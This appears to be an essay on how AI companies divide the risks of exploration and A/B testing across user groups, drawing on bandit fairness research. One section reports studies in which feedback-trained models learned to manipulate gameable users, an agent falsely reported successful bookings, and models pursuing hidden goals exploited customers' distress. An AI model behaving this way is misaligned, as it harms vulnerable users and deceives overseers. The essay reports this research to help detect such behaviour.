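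Subscribers gain from this arrangement. If the company could learn about them only from their own ratings, it would need about 111 trials, and they would lose 33 thumbs-ups. The number of trials required falls with the square of the gap, and their gap is three times as large. With free users' ratings available, subscribers lose none, while free users lose 100 either way. Baek and Farias prove that this pattern is general in their model. If one group's best available arm is worse than every other group's, any policy with the lowest possible long-run regret leaves that group no better off than if it had learned alone.

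An upper-confidence-bound rule can put the cost of exploration on free users without anyone at the company intending it. The rule gives a user the new model when its optimistic estimate of that model's rate rises above the rate of the user's usual model. The estimate rises slowly while nobody is trying the new model, and it passes 60%, the rate of the free users' model, long before it could reach 80%, the rate of the paying users' model. A free user then gets the new model, the extra rating narrows the margin of uncertainty, and the estimate drops again. In Baek and Farias's simulation of a similar case with 3,000 users, the better-served group's regret stopped growing after about the first 200 users.

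The conflict disappears if the new model is the best one free users can get. If their usual model had a 40% approval rate, the company would move them to the new one anyway, and subscribers would benefit from the resulting ratings without making anyone worse off.

Baek and Farias treat unequal access to the arms as a separate fairness question, since it would remain even if the company knew every approval rate. But in this example, testing on free users loses fewer approvals because of that unequal access.

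### Sharing the cost by bargaining

To divide the trials more fairly, Baek and Farias use the bargaining theory that John Nash published in 1950. A group's gain is the regret it avoids compared with learning alone, and the Nash solution is the plan that maximizes the product of the groups' gains. The plan with the lowest total regret leaves at least one group with no gain, so its product is zero, the worst possible score.

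Nash showed that this is the only solution that meets four conditions. No other plan can make one group better off without making another worse off. Groups in identical positions must gain equally. Measuring a group's gains in different units or removing an option that wasn't chosen must not change the plan.

In the example, moving n trials from free users to subscribers gives free users a gain of 0.1n and leaves subscribers with a gain of 33.3 − 0.3n. The product of these gains is largest when n is about 56. The table compares this plan with others, including one that minimizes the larger of the two groups' losses, which is the aim of *Collaborative Min-Max Regret in Grouped Multi-Armed Bandits* (2025).

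| Plan | Trials on free users | Trials on subscribers | Free users' loss | Subscribers' loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each group learns alone | 1,000 | 111 | 100 | 33 | 133 |
| Lowest total loss | 1,000 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Nash solution | 944 | 56 | 94 | 17 | 111 |
| Smallest worst loss | 750 | 250 | 75 | 75 | 150 |
| Even split | 500 | 500 | 50 | 150 | 200 |

Under the last two plans, subscribers lose more than they would have lost alone, so they would be better off if the company kept the two groups' data apart. The Nash solution avoids this, but free users still bear 85% of the total loss. Its baseline favours subscribers, who need few trials on their own because they already have a much better model. Someone who thinks this baseline is unfair has little reason to accept the Nash solution.

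Baek and Farias's algorithm, PF-UCB, estimates the right shares as ratings come in. When a user arrives, it finds the arms that currently have the highest optimistic estimate for at least one group. If the user's group has had less than its share of the trials of one of these arms, the user gets that arm. Otherwise, the user gets the arm with the best average so far.

The price of fairness is the fraction of the total saving that a company gives up by using the Nash solution. In the example, the cheapest plan saves 33 thumbs-ups compared with learning alone and the Nash solution saves 22, so the price is a third. Baek and Farias prove that for G groups

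price ≤ 1 − r(2√G − 1)/G,

where r compares the groups' largest possible gains, dividing the smallest by the largest. (A group's largest possible gain is the most it could get without leaving another group worse off than if it had learned alone.) When r is 1, the limit is about 9% for two groups, 25% for four and 64% for 25. In the example r is a third and the limit is 70%, more than twice the actual price. They also prove a limit of one half for cases like this one, in which each arm is open either to every group or to only one.

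In randomly generated problems, the median price was lower, at 7% for three groups and 1.5% for fifty. In a set of problems designed to be lopsided, where one group could use every arm and each other group could use only two, the median rose from 33% to 52% as the number of groups grew.

Baek and Farias's case study uses records of 5,700 patients taking warfarin, a drug whose correct dose varies up to tenfold between people. The arms are a low, a medium and a high dose. Regret is roughly the number of patients who get the wrong dose, expressed as a multiple of log T. The dataset divides patients into three races, which they label A, B and C.

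| Race | Regret if each race learns alone | Regret under the cheapest policy | Regret under the Nash solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25.6 | 1.9 | 0.0 |
| B | 74.8 | 5.6 | 25.4 |
| C | 78.6 | 71.1 | 54.0 |
| All patients | 179.1 | 78.6 | 79.4 |

Under the policy with the lowest total regret, race C incurs 90% of the regret, and sharing data with the other groups reduces its regret by only 7.6. The Nash solution increases that reduction to 24.6 while raising total regret by just 1%. Regret is still distributed very unequally, since race A incurs none. When Baek and Farias grouped patients by age instead, the Nash solution increased the reduction for those under 70 from 13.1 to 15.4, and the total reduction fell by about 6%.

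These figures come from solving equations with the rewards already known, so they describe a very long run of patients, not an actual trial. Still, they suggest that a company may be able to spread regret much more evenly across groups with little increase in the total, if it measures regret by group. A company that tracks only total regret would see almost no difference between 78.6 and 79.4.

### When other users' data makes a group worse off

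In Baek and Farias's long-run analysis of the two groups, neither group loses more by sharing data than it would alone under the policy with the lowest loss. Raghavan and colleagues give an example in which one group does lose more.

An algorithm recommends driving routes over two bridges, and which ones drivers can reach depends on where they start. Of a million drivers, 950,000 (95%) are in the majority and can reach only the top bridge. Of the 50,000 in the minority, 47,500 (95%) can reach only the bottom bridge and 2,500 (5%) can use either. Only these 2,500 can suffer regret, because the others have no choice. The bridges' average rewards differ by 1/√T, or 0.001 in this case, where T is the number of drivers.

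The gap is so small that an upper-confidence-bound rule mostly picks whichever bridge has been used less. With everyone in the data, that is the bottom bridge, so the rule sends most of the 2,500 there. If it learned from the minority alone, the less-used bridge would be the top one. When the top bridge is better, the minority's regret stays below a constant however many drivers there are if the rule learns only from the minority, but it grows like √T if the majority's data is added. When the bottom bridge is better, adding the majority's data helps the minority by just as much.

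Raghavan and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can always do as well for the minority as the better of two options, learning with the majority or learning without it. If the two bridges are equally likely to be the better one, any algorithm has an expected minority regret of order √T, because a gap of 0.001 is hard to detect even with results from a million drivers.

The amounts are small. If all 2,500 drivers took the wrong bridge, their total regret would be 2.5, and with a hundred times as many drivers it would be 25. But the example contradicts the assumption that more data can only help.

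Baek and Farias reply that the effect depends on a fixed number of drivers, since Raghavan and colleagues choose the gap to suit that number. If the gap stays at 0.001 while the number of drivers keeps growing, the drivers with no choice eventually supply enough data on both bridges to show which is better. The majority then does harm only in the early period, and that harm becomes negligible next to log T. In the long run, the majority's presence can only help.

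Baek and Farias are right about the long run, but an assistant may never reach it. Cursor produces several checkpoints a day, so many differences between consecutive checkpoints are probably too small to detect before the company replaces both. For a product like that, the whole comparison could fall within the early period that Baek and Farias leave out. Raghavan and colleagues themselves show that the harm to minorities almost vanishes under a greedy policy when users' contexts are varied enough.

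### Free riders

Jung, Kannan and Lutz (2018), in *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding*, calculate how much someone can gain by letting others explore. A learner working alone can't stop its regret from growing, but they prove that a free rider who watches this learner can keep its own regret below a constant forever.

One way to free ride is to use the learner's results, much as diners pick a restaurant from other people's ratings. This works provided the learner keeps trying every arm often enough for the averages to be reliable, as the standard algorithms do. The free rider may not need the results, because a good learner will end up choosing the best arm most of the time, so the free rider can see which arm the learner uses most.

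Free riding gets harder when people want different things. In the version with contexts, the free rider's own context has to be a combination of the explorers' contexts, and the free rider has to know both those contexts and the rewards. Suppose a context records how much of a person's use is legal work and how much is programming. Tests on people who only program don't show which model suits a law firm, because no combination of their contexts includes legal work. Tests on programmers and lawyers together would also cover a firm that does some of each.

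Free riding may also mean that nobody explores. Jung and colleagues cite economic models in which each person wants others to try the risky option, so everyone is drawn to the safe one. ChatGPT users face a mild form of this problem when asked to compare two answers, since each person saves time by skipping the question and still gets the model that other people's votes produce.

### Whether today's user gets anything back

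The burden of exploration can be divided by individual as well as by group, because each exploratory answer burdens one user for the sake of later ones. Microsoft's *Incentivizing information explorers (when they’d really rather exploit)* compares this to staying at an untried hotel, where one guest's bad night serves as a warning to later travellers. Barman and colleagues model every user as a separate person who arrives once, so in their model nobody who receives a bad answer gets better ones later in return.

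Many users do come back, however. Suppose a variant has a one in five chance of being two percentage points better than the default and is otherwise one point worse. Each test answer then lowers a user's expected thumbs-ups by 0.8 × 0.01 − 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.004. If the test is always accurate and the company launches only a better variant, each later answer raises them by 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.004. Someone who gets ten test answers therefore makes up the expected loss after ten later answers, which might take a regular user only days, but someone who asks about a rental deposit and never returns doesn't make it up.

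That comparison is with a company that never tests anything. Participants can always expect to do worse than people left out of the test, who get the improved model too. The obvious remedy is to rotate participants. If a company runs 100 tests a year and draws a new random 1% of users for each, users are in one test on average, but about 37% are in none and about 8% are in three or more. If it used the same 1% every time, those people would be in all 100.

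The benefits of exploration are hard to measure because, in an ordinary A/B test, whatever the platform learns from one group can improve what the other group sees. Su et al. (2023) report that such tests on recommendation platforms often show neutral or negative effects on engagement and miss the long-term benefits. They propose measuring how exploration changes the collection of items that the platform can recommend, and then how that affects users' experience.

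When exploration teaches a system about one person, that person benefits directly. Schnabel, Bennett and colleagues (2018), in *Short-Term Satisfaction and Long-Term Coverage*, study recommenders that show people items outside their known interests to discover new ones, giving up some satisfaction now for the chance of more later. Suppose 30% of an assistant's users would approve of brief answers 40 points more often than detailed ones, and the other 70% would approve of them 40 points less often. Giving everyone five brief answers instead of detailed ones would lose an average of 0.8 thumbs-ups per user. If those five tries correctly show who likes the brief style, each later answer gains 0.12 thumbs-ups on average, which makes up the average loss after about seven more questions. Asking people which style they want would lose even less, and OpenAI partly does this by letting ChatGPT users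 choose a personality.

None of this arithmetic helps someone who suffers a serious loss, such as a missed legal deadline.

### How AI products divide the burden

*Exploring or Exploiting?* (Bird, Barocas and colleagues, 2016) lists three duties for companies whose systems experiment on users automatically: protecting users' autonomy, minimizing their risk and distributing that risk fairly. The third duty is well established in clinical research, where international guidelines require researchers to spread burdens and benefits equitably and to justify leaving a group out, according to *Multi-disciplinary fairness considerations in machine learning for clinical trials* (Chien, Deliu and colleagues, 2022).

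AI companies say little about how they choose who gets a variant. In their accounts of the April 2025 update and the Grok 4.1 rollout, OpenAI and xAI don't say whether free users were more likely than subscribers to get the new version. Readers therefore can't tell from these accounts whether either company follows the plan with the lowest total regret in Baek and Farias's example.

Paying has protected some users from unwanted changes, but not all. Subscribers who disliked GPT-5 could go back to GPT-4o, while free users could not. Anthropic, however, tested removing Claude Code on new Pro subscribers, who had not yet come to depend on it. Testing on newcomers spares people who would have to change how they work, but the loss then falls on the users who know least about what they are missing.

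If a provider exempts its business accounts from live tests but keeps the tests the same size, everyone else becomes more likely to get a variant. Their chance rises by about 11% if business accounts are 10% of users, and tenfold if they are 90%. The exempt businesses avoid the variants that fail and get each new model only after other people have tried it, which makes them free riders in Jung and colleagues' sense. But if their questions differ from other people's, the provider may launch a model that suits them poorly, because it was never tested on their kind of work. Medicine has had this problem for decades. Chien and colleagues point out that women have markedly more adverse drug reactions than men, yet few trials examine differences between the sexes.

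Launching in one country first also makes its residents take the early risk for everybody else. Their reactions may not predict what people elsewhere will think, particularly those who use another language.

Opt-in testing, such as the "alpha" phase that OpenAI promised, puts the burden on people who have accepted it. Volunteers also get new models early, which many of them presumably want. But because there are fewer volunteers than users, each one is more likely to be included in a test. A test that needs 33,600 people on the variant reaches about one in 300 users of a product with 10 million users. If 1% of users volunteer and the company tests only on them, it reaches about one volunteer in three. Volunteers may also be more forgiving than other users, or more interested in novelty, so a company might still need a small random test afterwards.

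A setting that keeps a person's conversations out of training doesn't necessarily keep that person out of tests. A provider could honour the setting and still give the person a variant being tested. If it also left their reactions out of its results, they would bear the risk without contributing to what the company learns. A user who wants to avoid experiments would need a separate switch, like the one requested on OpenAI's forum for turning off prompts that show two answers.

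With continuous training, as at Cursor, users bear the burden of exploration in proportion to how much they use the assistant. If every user gets each new checkpoint, the programmers who make the most requests see the most bad suggestions from a faulty one. They also benefit most from a good one, so this may be one of the fairer arrangements, at least for people who keep using the product.

Companies can also compensate users after the fact. When Anthropic reset Claude Code subscribers' usage limits, people who had weeks of work spoiled by a faulty change got the same reset as people who had barely used the program. The company could have matched compensation more closely to exposure if it had a record of who got which version and when, which any provider needs to keep to run a proper A/B test.

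## Keeping exploration away from high-stakes questions and vulnerable users

Resetting a usage limit can make up for a spoiled afternoon of programming, but not for a lost legal claim or a mental health crisis. A company can decide beforehand to explore little, or not at all, where a bad answer could do lasting damage. Such a rule has five steps:

1. Classify the question and the user, based on the message, the conversation so far and the account.
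2. Look up the limits for that class: the exploration rate, which is the chance that a variant answers, and the list of permitted variants.
3. Serve an answer by a random draw within those limits, and record the class, the probability and the result.
4. Monitor warning signs separately for each class.
5. Fall back to the default if a warning sign crosses its limit, or if the classifier fails or is unsure.

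For example, a company might let variants answer 5% of recipe questions, 0.5% of questions about money and no questions about medication. Tom's question about his rental deposit would then almost certainly have gone to the default, which mentions the deadline.

The class can change during a conversation. Someone using a variant may ask about recipes for ten turns and then mention suicidal thoughts. The company should move that person to the default at once but keep counting them in the variant's results. Suppose 100 people in the default group and 200 in an equally large variant group begin to show distress during a test. If the company drops all 300 from the analysis, it loses the evidence that the variant may be causing distress.

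### What makes a question high-stakes

The stakes depend on how much harm a bad answer could do, whether the user can undo it, and whether the user can tell in time that the answer was bad.

| Task | Likely harm from a bad answer | Can the user undo it? | Will the user notice in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a line of code | A wasted second | Yes | Usually |
| Recovering a rental deposit | Lost money | Not after the deadline | Probably not |
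| Choosing a dose of medicine | Serious illness | Often not | Often not |
| Letting an agent delete old files | Lost work | Only with a backup | Perhaps weeks later |

A company can set the number of exposures partly by how much harm a variant could do. Suppose staff judge that a variant could at worst cause one extra serious harm per 10,000 legal questions and one per 10 million recipe questions. If the company accepts at most one expected extra case in each category, it can allow 10,000 exposures on legal questions and 10 million on recipe questions.

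The other two factors decide whether monitoring and falling back can work. Falling back protects later users but doesn't help people who have already acted on a bad answer. Users who can't recognize a bad answer won't give it a thumbs-down, so the warning signs don't appear. Suppose a variant gives legal advice to 1,000 people a day and misleads ten of them. If they notice the same day, the company can stop the test after about ten cases, but if they find out six weeks later, the variant will have misled about 420 people.

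### Agents whose actions can't be undone

A user who gets bad advice from an assistant can still decide not to follow it. That safeguard is missing when the assistant acts as an agent, sending emails, making payments or running commands for the user. If an agent pays the wrong company, the damage is done before the user sees the result, and the user may not see it at all.

One advantage of agents is that a company can often make their actions smaller. Dragazis and Pacchiano show how to loosen a limit on the size of an action as evidence comes in. In their dosing model, a dose of zero is always safe, so the algorithm needs no proven starting treatment. Before it has data, it calculates the largest first dose from the worst expected cost that the designers consider possible. With a cost threshold of 0.5, noise of 0.2, a 1% accepted chance of exceeding the threshold and a worst expected cost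 of 1, the first dose can be at most about 31% of full strength. If data then show that the expected cost is 0.4, the limit rises to about 50%.

A company could similarly let a new agent issue refunds of up to $20 at first and raise the limit as results arrive. The equivalent of a zero dose is for the agent to draft the action and ask the user to approve it. The dosing algorithm learns nothing from patients who get no dose, but the company can still learn from a draft whether the user accepts the plan. It can't learn what would have happened if the agent had carried out the plan.

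### How many vulnerable users a test reaches

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that, in a given week, 0.07% of active users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so a test on a random 1% would cover about 8 million people. About 5,600 of them would show possible signs of psychosis or mania, about 12,000 would have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 12,000 would show signs of heightened emotional attachment.

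If a classifier catches 90% of the 5,600 and the company keeps them out of the test, 560 remain. If the classifier also wrongly flags 2% of everyone else, it removes about 160,000 other people, and only about 3% of those removed show the signs it is meant to detect. But these false alarms do little harm. A person flagged by mistake gets the default, as 99% of users do anyway, and the company can replace the people it removed by drawing about 2% more.

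The same classifier would be poor at detecting harm. Suppose the company counts flagged users, and the variant raises the number who show signs of psychosis or mania by 10%. The classifier would flag about 500 more people in the variant group than in a default group of the same size. But with about 165,000 flags in each group, chance alone typically produces a difference of about 575. A stricter classifier that catches only half of the real cases but wrongly flags only 1 in 10,000 other people would produce about 3,600 flags per group. The variant would add 280 flags, well above the typical chance difference of about 85. A company therefore needs a loose classifier to decide whom to exclude and a strict one to detect harm.

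The estimate of 5,600 may be too low for a longer test, because OpenAI counted people in a single week. If different people showed signs each week, a four-week test would reach up to 22,400. The estimate also leaves out people who are at risk but show no signs yet. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people prone to delusional thinking are among the most vulnerable to a chatbot's constant validation, and studies suggest they could be 5% to 15% of the population. That would be 400,000 to 1.2 million people in the test, and a classifier that reads conversations can't find those who show no signs.

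OpenAI warns that its figures may change significantly as its methods improve. When it described new safeguards in May 2026, it called such conversations rare but gave no new estimate.

The company needs to classify users as well as messages. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but only 0.01% of messages do. If those users write as many messages as anyone else, only about one in seven of their messages shows the signs. A rule that checked each message alone could give them an experimental variant for the other six.

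### What OpenAI does for users in distress

When OpenAI tested the flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025, it lacked the information to exclude vulnerable users. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, its investigators were looking for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, and did not yet search conversations for signs of self-harm or distress.

OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2 September 2025) announced that the company would soon send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. By 28 September, OpenAI was testing the system. Responding to strong reactions from people who used GPT-4o, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the system switches models temporarily and message by message, and that ChatGPT will name the active model if a user asks (Willison, 2025).

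The safeguard was therefore also a live test on people in sensitive conversations. A company that excludes these people from every experiment can't find out in practice how to treat them better.

In December 2025, OpenAI removed automatic switching. Storyboard18 (2025) reports that this also ended the routing of sensitive conversations, because OpenAI considered its newer model, GPT-5.2 Instant, good enough to handle them. The change makes it more important to know whether a live test can give someone in distress a different model.

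On 14 May 2026, OpenAI introduced a partial remedy for the weakness of judging messages one at a time. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier signs of serious risk that ChatGPT keeps for a limited time and uses in later conversations. In OpenAI's own simulations of high-risk situations, its updates improved the rate of safe responses across several conversations by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others, but OpenAI doesn't give the rates themselves. It also found that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary responses with and without the summaries. A company could use such notes to exclude a person from experiments for some weeks after a crisis.

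### Age prediction

On 20 January 2026, OpenAI began to estimate which ChatGPT accounts belong to minors. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists signals such as account age, the hours when someone is active, patterns of use and the age the user gives. The system restricts content such as graphic violence and romantic role play for predicted minors. It also applies the restrictions when it is unsure, and adults can remove them by taking a selfie for an identity-checking firm.

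A false alarm does more harm here than in an exclusion rule, because the person loses features and has to prove their age to get them back. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that the system had labelled some adults as teenagers and that frustrated users saw the remedy as an invasion of privacy. A provider that tries to avoid such complaints will miss more minors. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* summarizes a Wall Street Journal report that the system at one point took about 12% of minors for adults and that around 100 million teenagers used ChatGPT every week. A random 1% test would include about a million of these teenagers, and an exclusion rule with that error rate would fail to remove about 120,000. OpenAI told the Journal that its system performs to industry standards and that no such system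 will ever be foolproof.

Since 18 August 2026, OpenAI has placed users who say they are 13 to 17, or whom its system takes for minors, in a separate version of ChatGPT with stronger protections (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). An account can move into the teen version even if the user has given an adult's date of birth, and OpenAI shows no ads there (OpenAI help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*).

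OpenAI does not state in any of these descriptions that it excludes minors or people in distress from its live tests. The closest option on the help page is the setting that keeps a user's data out of model training. A teenager with every protection OpenAI lists could still be in the test group for a new model.

### Training that finds susceptible users

A company can use a classifier to keep exploration away from vulnerable users, but training on user feedback can also teach the assistant itself to identify these users and treat them worse. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*.

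The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model already trained to be safe. In one setting, it acted as a therapist for people with problems such as gambling or drinking. Another language model played each user and rated the reply. In every round, the researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-ups and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-downs, trained the model to favor the kind of replies that got thumbs-ups, and collected new conversations with the updated model.

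Only 2% of the users were "gameable", meaning they rewarded encouragement of their harmful habits. Each user came with a short background note, much like an assistant's memory, and the notes for this 2% implied that they were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot. After training, the model encouraged these users' harmful habits but gave nearly everyone else appropriate advice.

In further experiments, where half of the users were gameable, the model learned to target them even when the notes did not mention gullibility. When the notes differed only in favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the others, the model learned to rely on the colour, and did so faster than it had with gullibility. When both kinds of user opened with identical messages, the model could distinguish them only by their later replies. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users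 and 20% of those with the others.

The model also has trouble detecting gameable users when they are rare. If the rates of 75% and 20% held when only 2% of users were gameable, about 13 in every 14 harmful replies would go to people who disliked them. Ratings would fall, and training should make the model more cautious. Williams and colleagues also expect the rates to depend on the share of gameable users. Targeting is therefore most likely where the assistant knows something about the person, for example through a memory feature.

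An A/B test could favor a model that does this. Suppose gameable users are 2% of the total and their approval rises from 30% to 90%, while everyone else's stays at 70%. Average approval rises by 1.2 points, and the variant wins. Reading replies helps only if the sample is large, since only about four of 200 randomly chosen replies would go to gameable users. If these users were as rare as those with signs of psychosis or mania, staff would have to read about 4,300 replies for a 95% chance of seeing at least one sent to one of them.

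Standard evaluations did not detect the problem either. With 2% of users gameable, the trained model scored no worse than the original on tests of sycophancy and toxicity. When Williams and colleagues mixed safety examples into the training, the test scores improved but the harmful behaviour barely fell, even when those examples made up 75% of the data.

They also had another model remove harmful conversations before each update. This often helped, but it had a side effect in a second setting, where an agent tried to book travel or tickets with a tool that always failed. Users couldn't see the tool's error and gave low ratings when the agent admitted it, so the agent learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Filtering stopped the lying, but the agent learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to detect.

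These users were language models instructed to reward harmful answers, so the experiments show what training can lead to if such people exist, but not how many real users would behave this way. Some settings were also deliberately unrealistic, such as the tool that never worked. The result held for other models with up to 27 billion parameters.

Newer models can single out vulnerable people without any feedback training. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, tested 15 models as customer-service assistants in 540 everyday situations. They first recorded which of two options each model recommended, then secretly instructed it to promote the other. In one example, a customer who was short of money asked an airline's assistant whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. The model recommended the refund in all 20 tries without the instruction, but with it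 suggested the voucher "considering how tight things are right now".

Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the hidden goal, and 12 of them used customers' distress or money trouble to do so. Jiang and colleagues compared messages that differed in one sentence, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now" and "Money is not an issue for me right now". Among the nine open-source models, the instruction raised the share of replies that exploited the customer's situation by 10.4 percentage points more for customers with money trouble than for those without it. The gap for distress was 6.7 points. The models exploited customers who said they knew little about the subject slightly less than those who said they knew a lot.

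The business sets the goal in this study, whereas in Williams and colleagues' experiments it comes from users' ratings. But the paired messages offer a way to check for harm that averages can hide. A company can send a new model the same question with and without a sign of vulnerability and compare the answers before any real user sees them. General-purpose language models were at most 62% accurate on average at recognizing the exploitative replies, while classifiers that the team trained for the purpose reached 79%, compared with 50% for guessing. The trained classifiers did worse on kinds of vulnerability that were missing from their training, so a monitor built to detect exploitation of distress may overlook exploitation of loneliness.

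### What mobile-health trials do

Mobile-health researchers have more experience of randomizing under limits. In a micro-randomized trial, an app randomizes each participant hundreds of times instead of once. HeartSteps, an app that Predrag Klasnja, Susan Murphy and colleagues tested, could suggest a walk or a break from sitting up to five times a day for six weeks, or 210 times per person. If a message was inappropriate, for example because the person was driving, the app sent none. Otherwise, it sent one with a fixed probability. The researchers could then compare the steps people took in the next half hour with and without a message.

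A later version used a bandit algorithm to choose the probability of sending a message at each moment, but the researchers kept that probability between 0.1 and 0.8. Someone who was available all day could therefore expect an average of 0.5 to 4 messages that day. The upper limit keeps the app from sending people too many messages, and the lower one keeps the estimates from becoming too noisy.

Researchers also monitor the algorithm while it runs, because missing data or a software fault could give participants the wrong treatment or spoil the results. They decide in advance what the app will do if the algorithm fails, such as sending messages with a fixed probability. The Oralytics team planned such fallbacks before starting its trial of messages that encourage people to brush their teeth.

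An assistant could use this design for some sensitive questions, exploring only among answers that experts already accept. For example, clinicians might approve two ways of replying to someone who reports a bad week, one that starts with a question and one that suggests calling a friend. The assistant would choose each with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8, and would exclude anyone in immediate danger.

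The comparison is limited because a suggestion to take a walk can do little harm, participants have agreed to take part, and the phone counts their steps within minutes. For someone in a mental health crisis, the outcome that matters may come weeks later, when the assistant can't observe it. Earlier messages can also change how people respond to later ones, and comparing outcomes over half an hour may miss that.

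### The people a test leaves out

Critics of excluding vulnerable users from exploration point to medicine, where doctors have long given children drugs that companies had tested only on adults. In the 1950s, some newborns died after treatment with the antibiotic chloramphenicol because their immature livers could not clear it. An assistant tested only on healthy adults could likewise fail teenagers or people in distress in ways that nobody has measured.

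Another problem is that people excluded from a test still get the variant if it launches to everyone. If a company keeps all 5,600 people with signs of psychosis or mania out of its 1% test and then releases the variant to everyone, about 560,000 such people get it at once. The exclusion would have protected 5,600 people for a few weeks, but it would also have prevented the company from collecting evidence that might have protected the rest.

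The excluded group can stay on the old default until there is separate evidence about the new model, but the old default may be more dangerous than the new model. In difficult mental health conversations, clinicians found 39% fewer undesired responses from OpenAI's October 2025 version of GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, so keeping people in distress on GPT-4o would have harmed some of them.

A company can also gather evidence without testing on live users. OpenAI has clinicians judge responses to difficult conversations, and it said in August 2026 that it had added tests against standards for under-18s to its system cards. These methods are safe but imprecise. Clinicians agreed on only 71% to 77% of the responses they judged. On OpenAI's automated test, the October update cut the share of mental health responses that fell short from 73% to 8%, a reduction of 89%. The company estimated a reduction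 of 65% in live traffic. The test uses cases chosen to be hard, so the two reductions needn't match, but the gap is a reason not to treat a good test score as proof of what users will get.

To get more medicines tested in children, the US Congress offered companies extra months of market exclusivity for paediatric studies in 1997 and gave regulators the power to require such studies in 2003. Researchers usually run these studies after adults have tried the drug, with smaller groups and closer supervision. An AI company could similarly test a variant first on ordinary questions from adults, then with clinicians, and then with volunteers from the excluded vulnerable group who know they are in a study. Providers can recruit people for such research, as OpenAI did for a month-long trial with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Volunteers who are well enough to sign up may still differ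 from people in crisis, so the company would have to keep monitoring vulnerable users closely after launch.

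## Exploration when users can switch to another provider

People who haven't volunteered for a test can still get out of it by switching to another assistant. How much the risk of losing users restrains a provider depends on who chooses the option being tested. When Yelp recommends a restaurant, the diner decides whether to go, so a platform that wants to learn about an untried restaurant has to persuade someone to eat there. A chatbot provider decides which model answers a question, often without the user knowing there was a choice, so it doesn't need to persuade anyone, but users who get poor answers can leave.

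### Persuading people to try an uncertain option

Kremer, Mansour and Perry (2014), in *Implementing the “Wisdom of the Crowd”*, asked how a platform can get self-interested users to explore without paying them. In their model, each user arrives once and wants the best expected result for themselves, and only the platform sees earlier users' results.

Suppose each arm has a fixed reward, which is either 0.9 or 0.3 for arm 1 and either 1 or 0 for arm 2, with each case equally likely. The average reward is 0.6 for arm 1 and 0.5 for arm 2, so the first user picks arm 1, and the platform learns its reward.

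If the platform publishes what it learns, nobody tries arm 2 when arm 1's reward is 0.9, because a certain 0.9 is better than arm 2's average of 0.5. A quarter of the time, arm 1's reward is 0.9 and arm 2's would have been 1, so the expected loss over a million users is about 25,000. If the platform publishes nothing, everyone picks arm 1 even when its reward is 0.3, and the expected loss is about 200,000.

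The platform does better if it recommends an arm and keeps its reasons to itself. It recommends arm 2 to the second user whenever arm 1 is poor, and with probability q when arm 1 is good. A user who gets this recommendation can't tell which case applies. Arm 2 is better than a poor arm 1 by 0.2 on average and worse than a good arm 1 by 0.4, so the expected gain from following the advice is

0.5 × 0.2 − 0.5q × 0.4 = 0.1 − 0.2q.

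This is at least zero when q is at most one half. A recommendation of arm 1 is also worth following, because the platform makes it only when arm 1 is good.

When q is one half, the platform has tried arm 2 in three quarters of cases by the time the third user arrives. In the remaining quarter, it can always recommend arm 2 to the third user, who can't tell these cases from those in which the platform already knows that arm 2's reward is 1. Following the recommendation still benefits that user by about 0.09 on average. Everyone from the fourth user on gets the better arm. Kremer and colleagues prove that in their model the number of users who get the worse option stays below a fixed limit, however many arrive.

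This leaves the second user worse off than they would be with full information. Following the advice gives them 0.6 on average, the same as ignoring the platform, instead of 0.7. The scheme also requires a real chance that arm 1 is worse than the other arm. If arm 1 gave either 0.9 or 0.6, the platform could not persuade anyone to try an arm worth 0.5.

Kremer and colleagues cite the navigation app Waze as a real-world example. Its president acknowledged that it sometimes sends a driver down a road because it has no information about that road. They add that Waze has to be careful how often it does this, or drivers will stop using it.

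Mansour, Slivkins and Syrgkanis (2015), in *Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration*, extend the idea to random rewards and more than two arms. They show how to convert almost any bandit algorithm into one whose advice is always worth following. The converted algorithm learns more slowly by a constant factor, which depends on how hard users are to persuade. Another of their algorithms has a startup loss that can grow exponentially with the number of arms. They regard it as a guarantee of fairness that no user expects to do worse by following the advice than by ignoring the platform.

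The guarantee assumes that users calculate probabilities correctly and trust the platform to follow its announced rule. The platform must also know something about users' prior beliefs. *Prior-Agnostic Incentive-Compatible Exploration* (2026) drops the assumption of a known shared belief and relies instead on users not knowing their place in the sequence. In the example, suppose the second and third users can't tell which of them came first. The platform can then send the second user to arm 2 every time, even though that user loses 0.1 on average, because either of them might be the third user, who gains 0.2 from the result. Users of an assistant usually don't know their place in the sequence, unless a notice tells them that they are trying a new version.

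An assistant that recommends hotels or products has to persuade users to try options they might not choose themselves, and the same problem arises when users pick a model from a menu. A provider that adds a new model to the menu gets ratings only from people who wanted to try it. Raghavan and colleagues point out that a greedy policy doesn't have to persuade users, since it recommends what they would choose for themselves. However, it can get stuck on a worse option.

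### Paying people to explore

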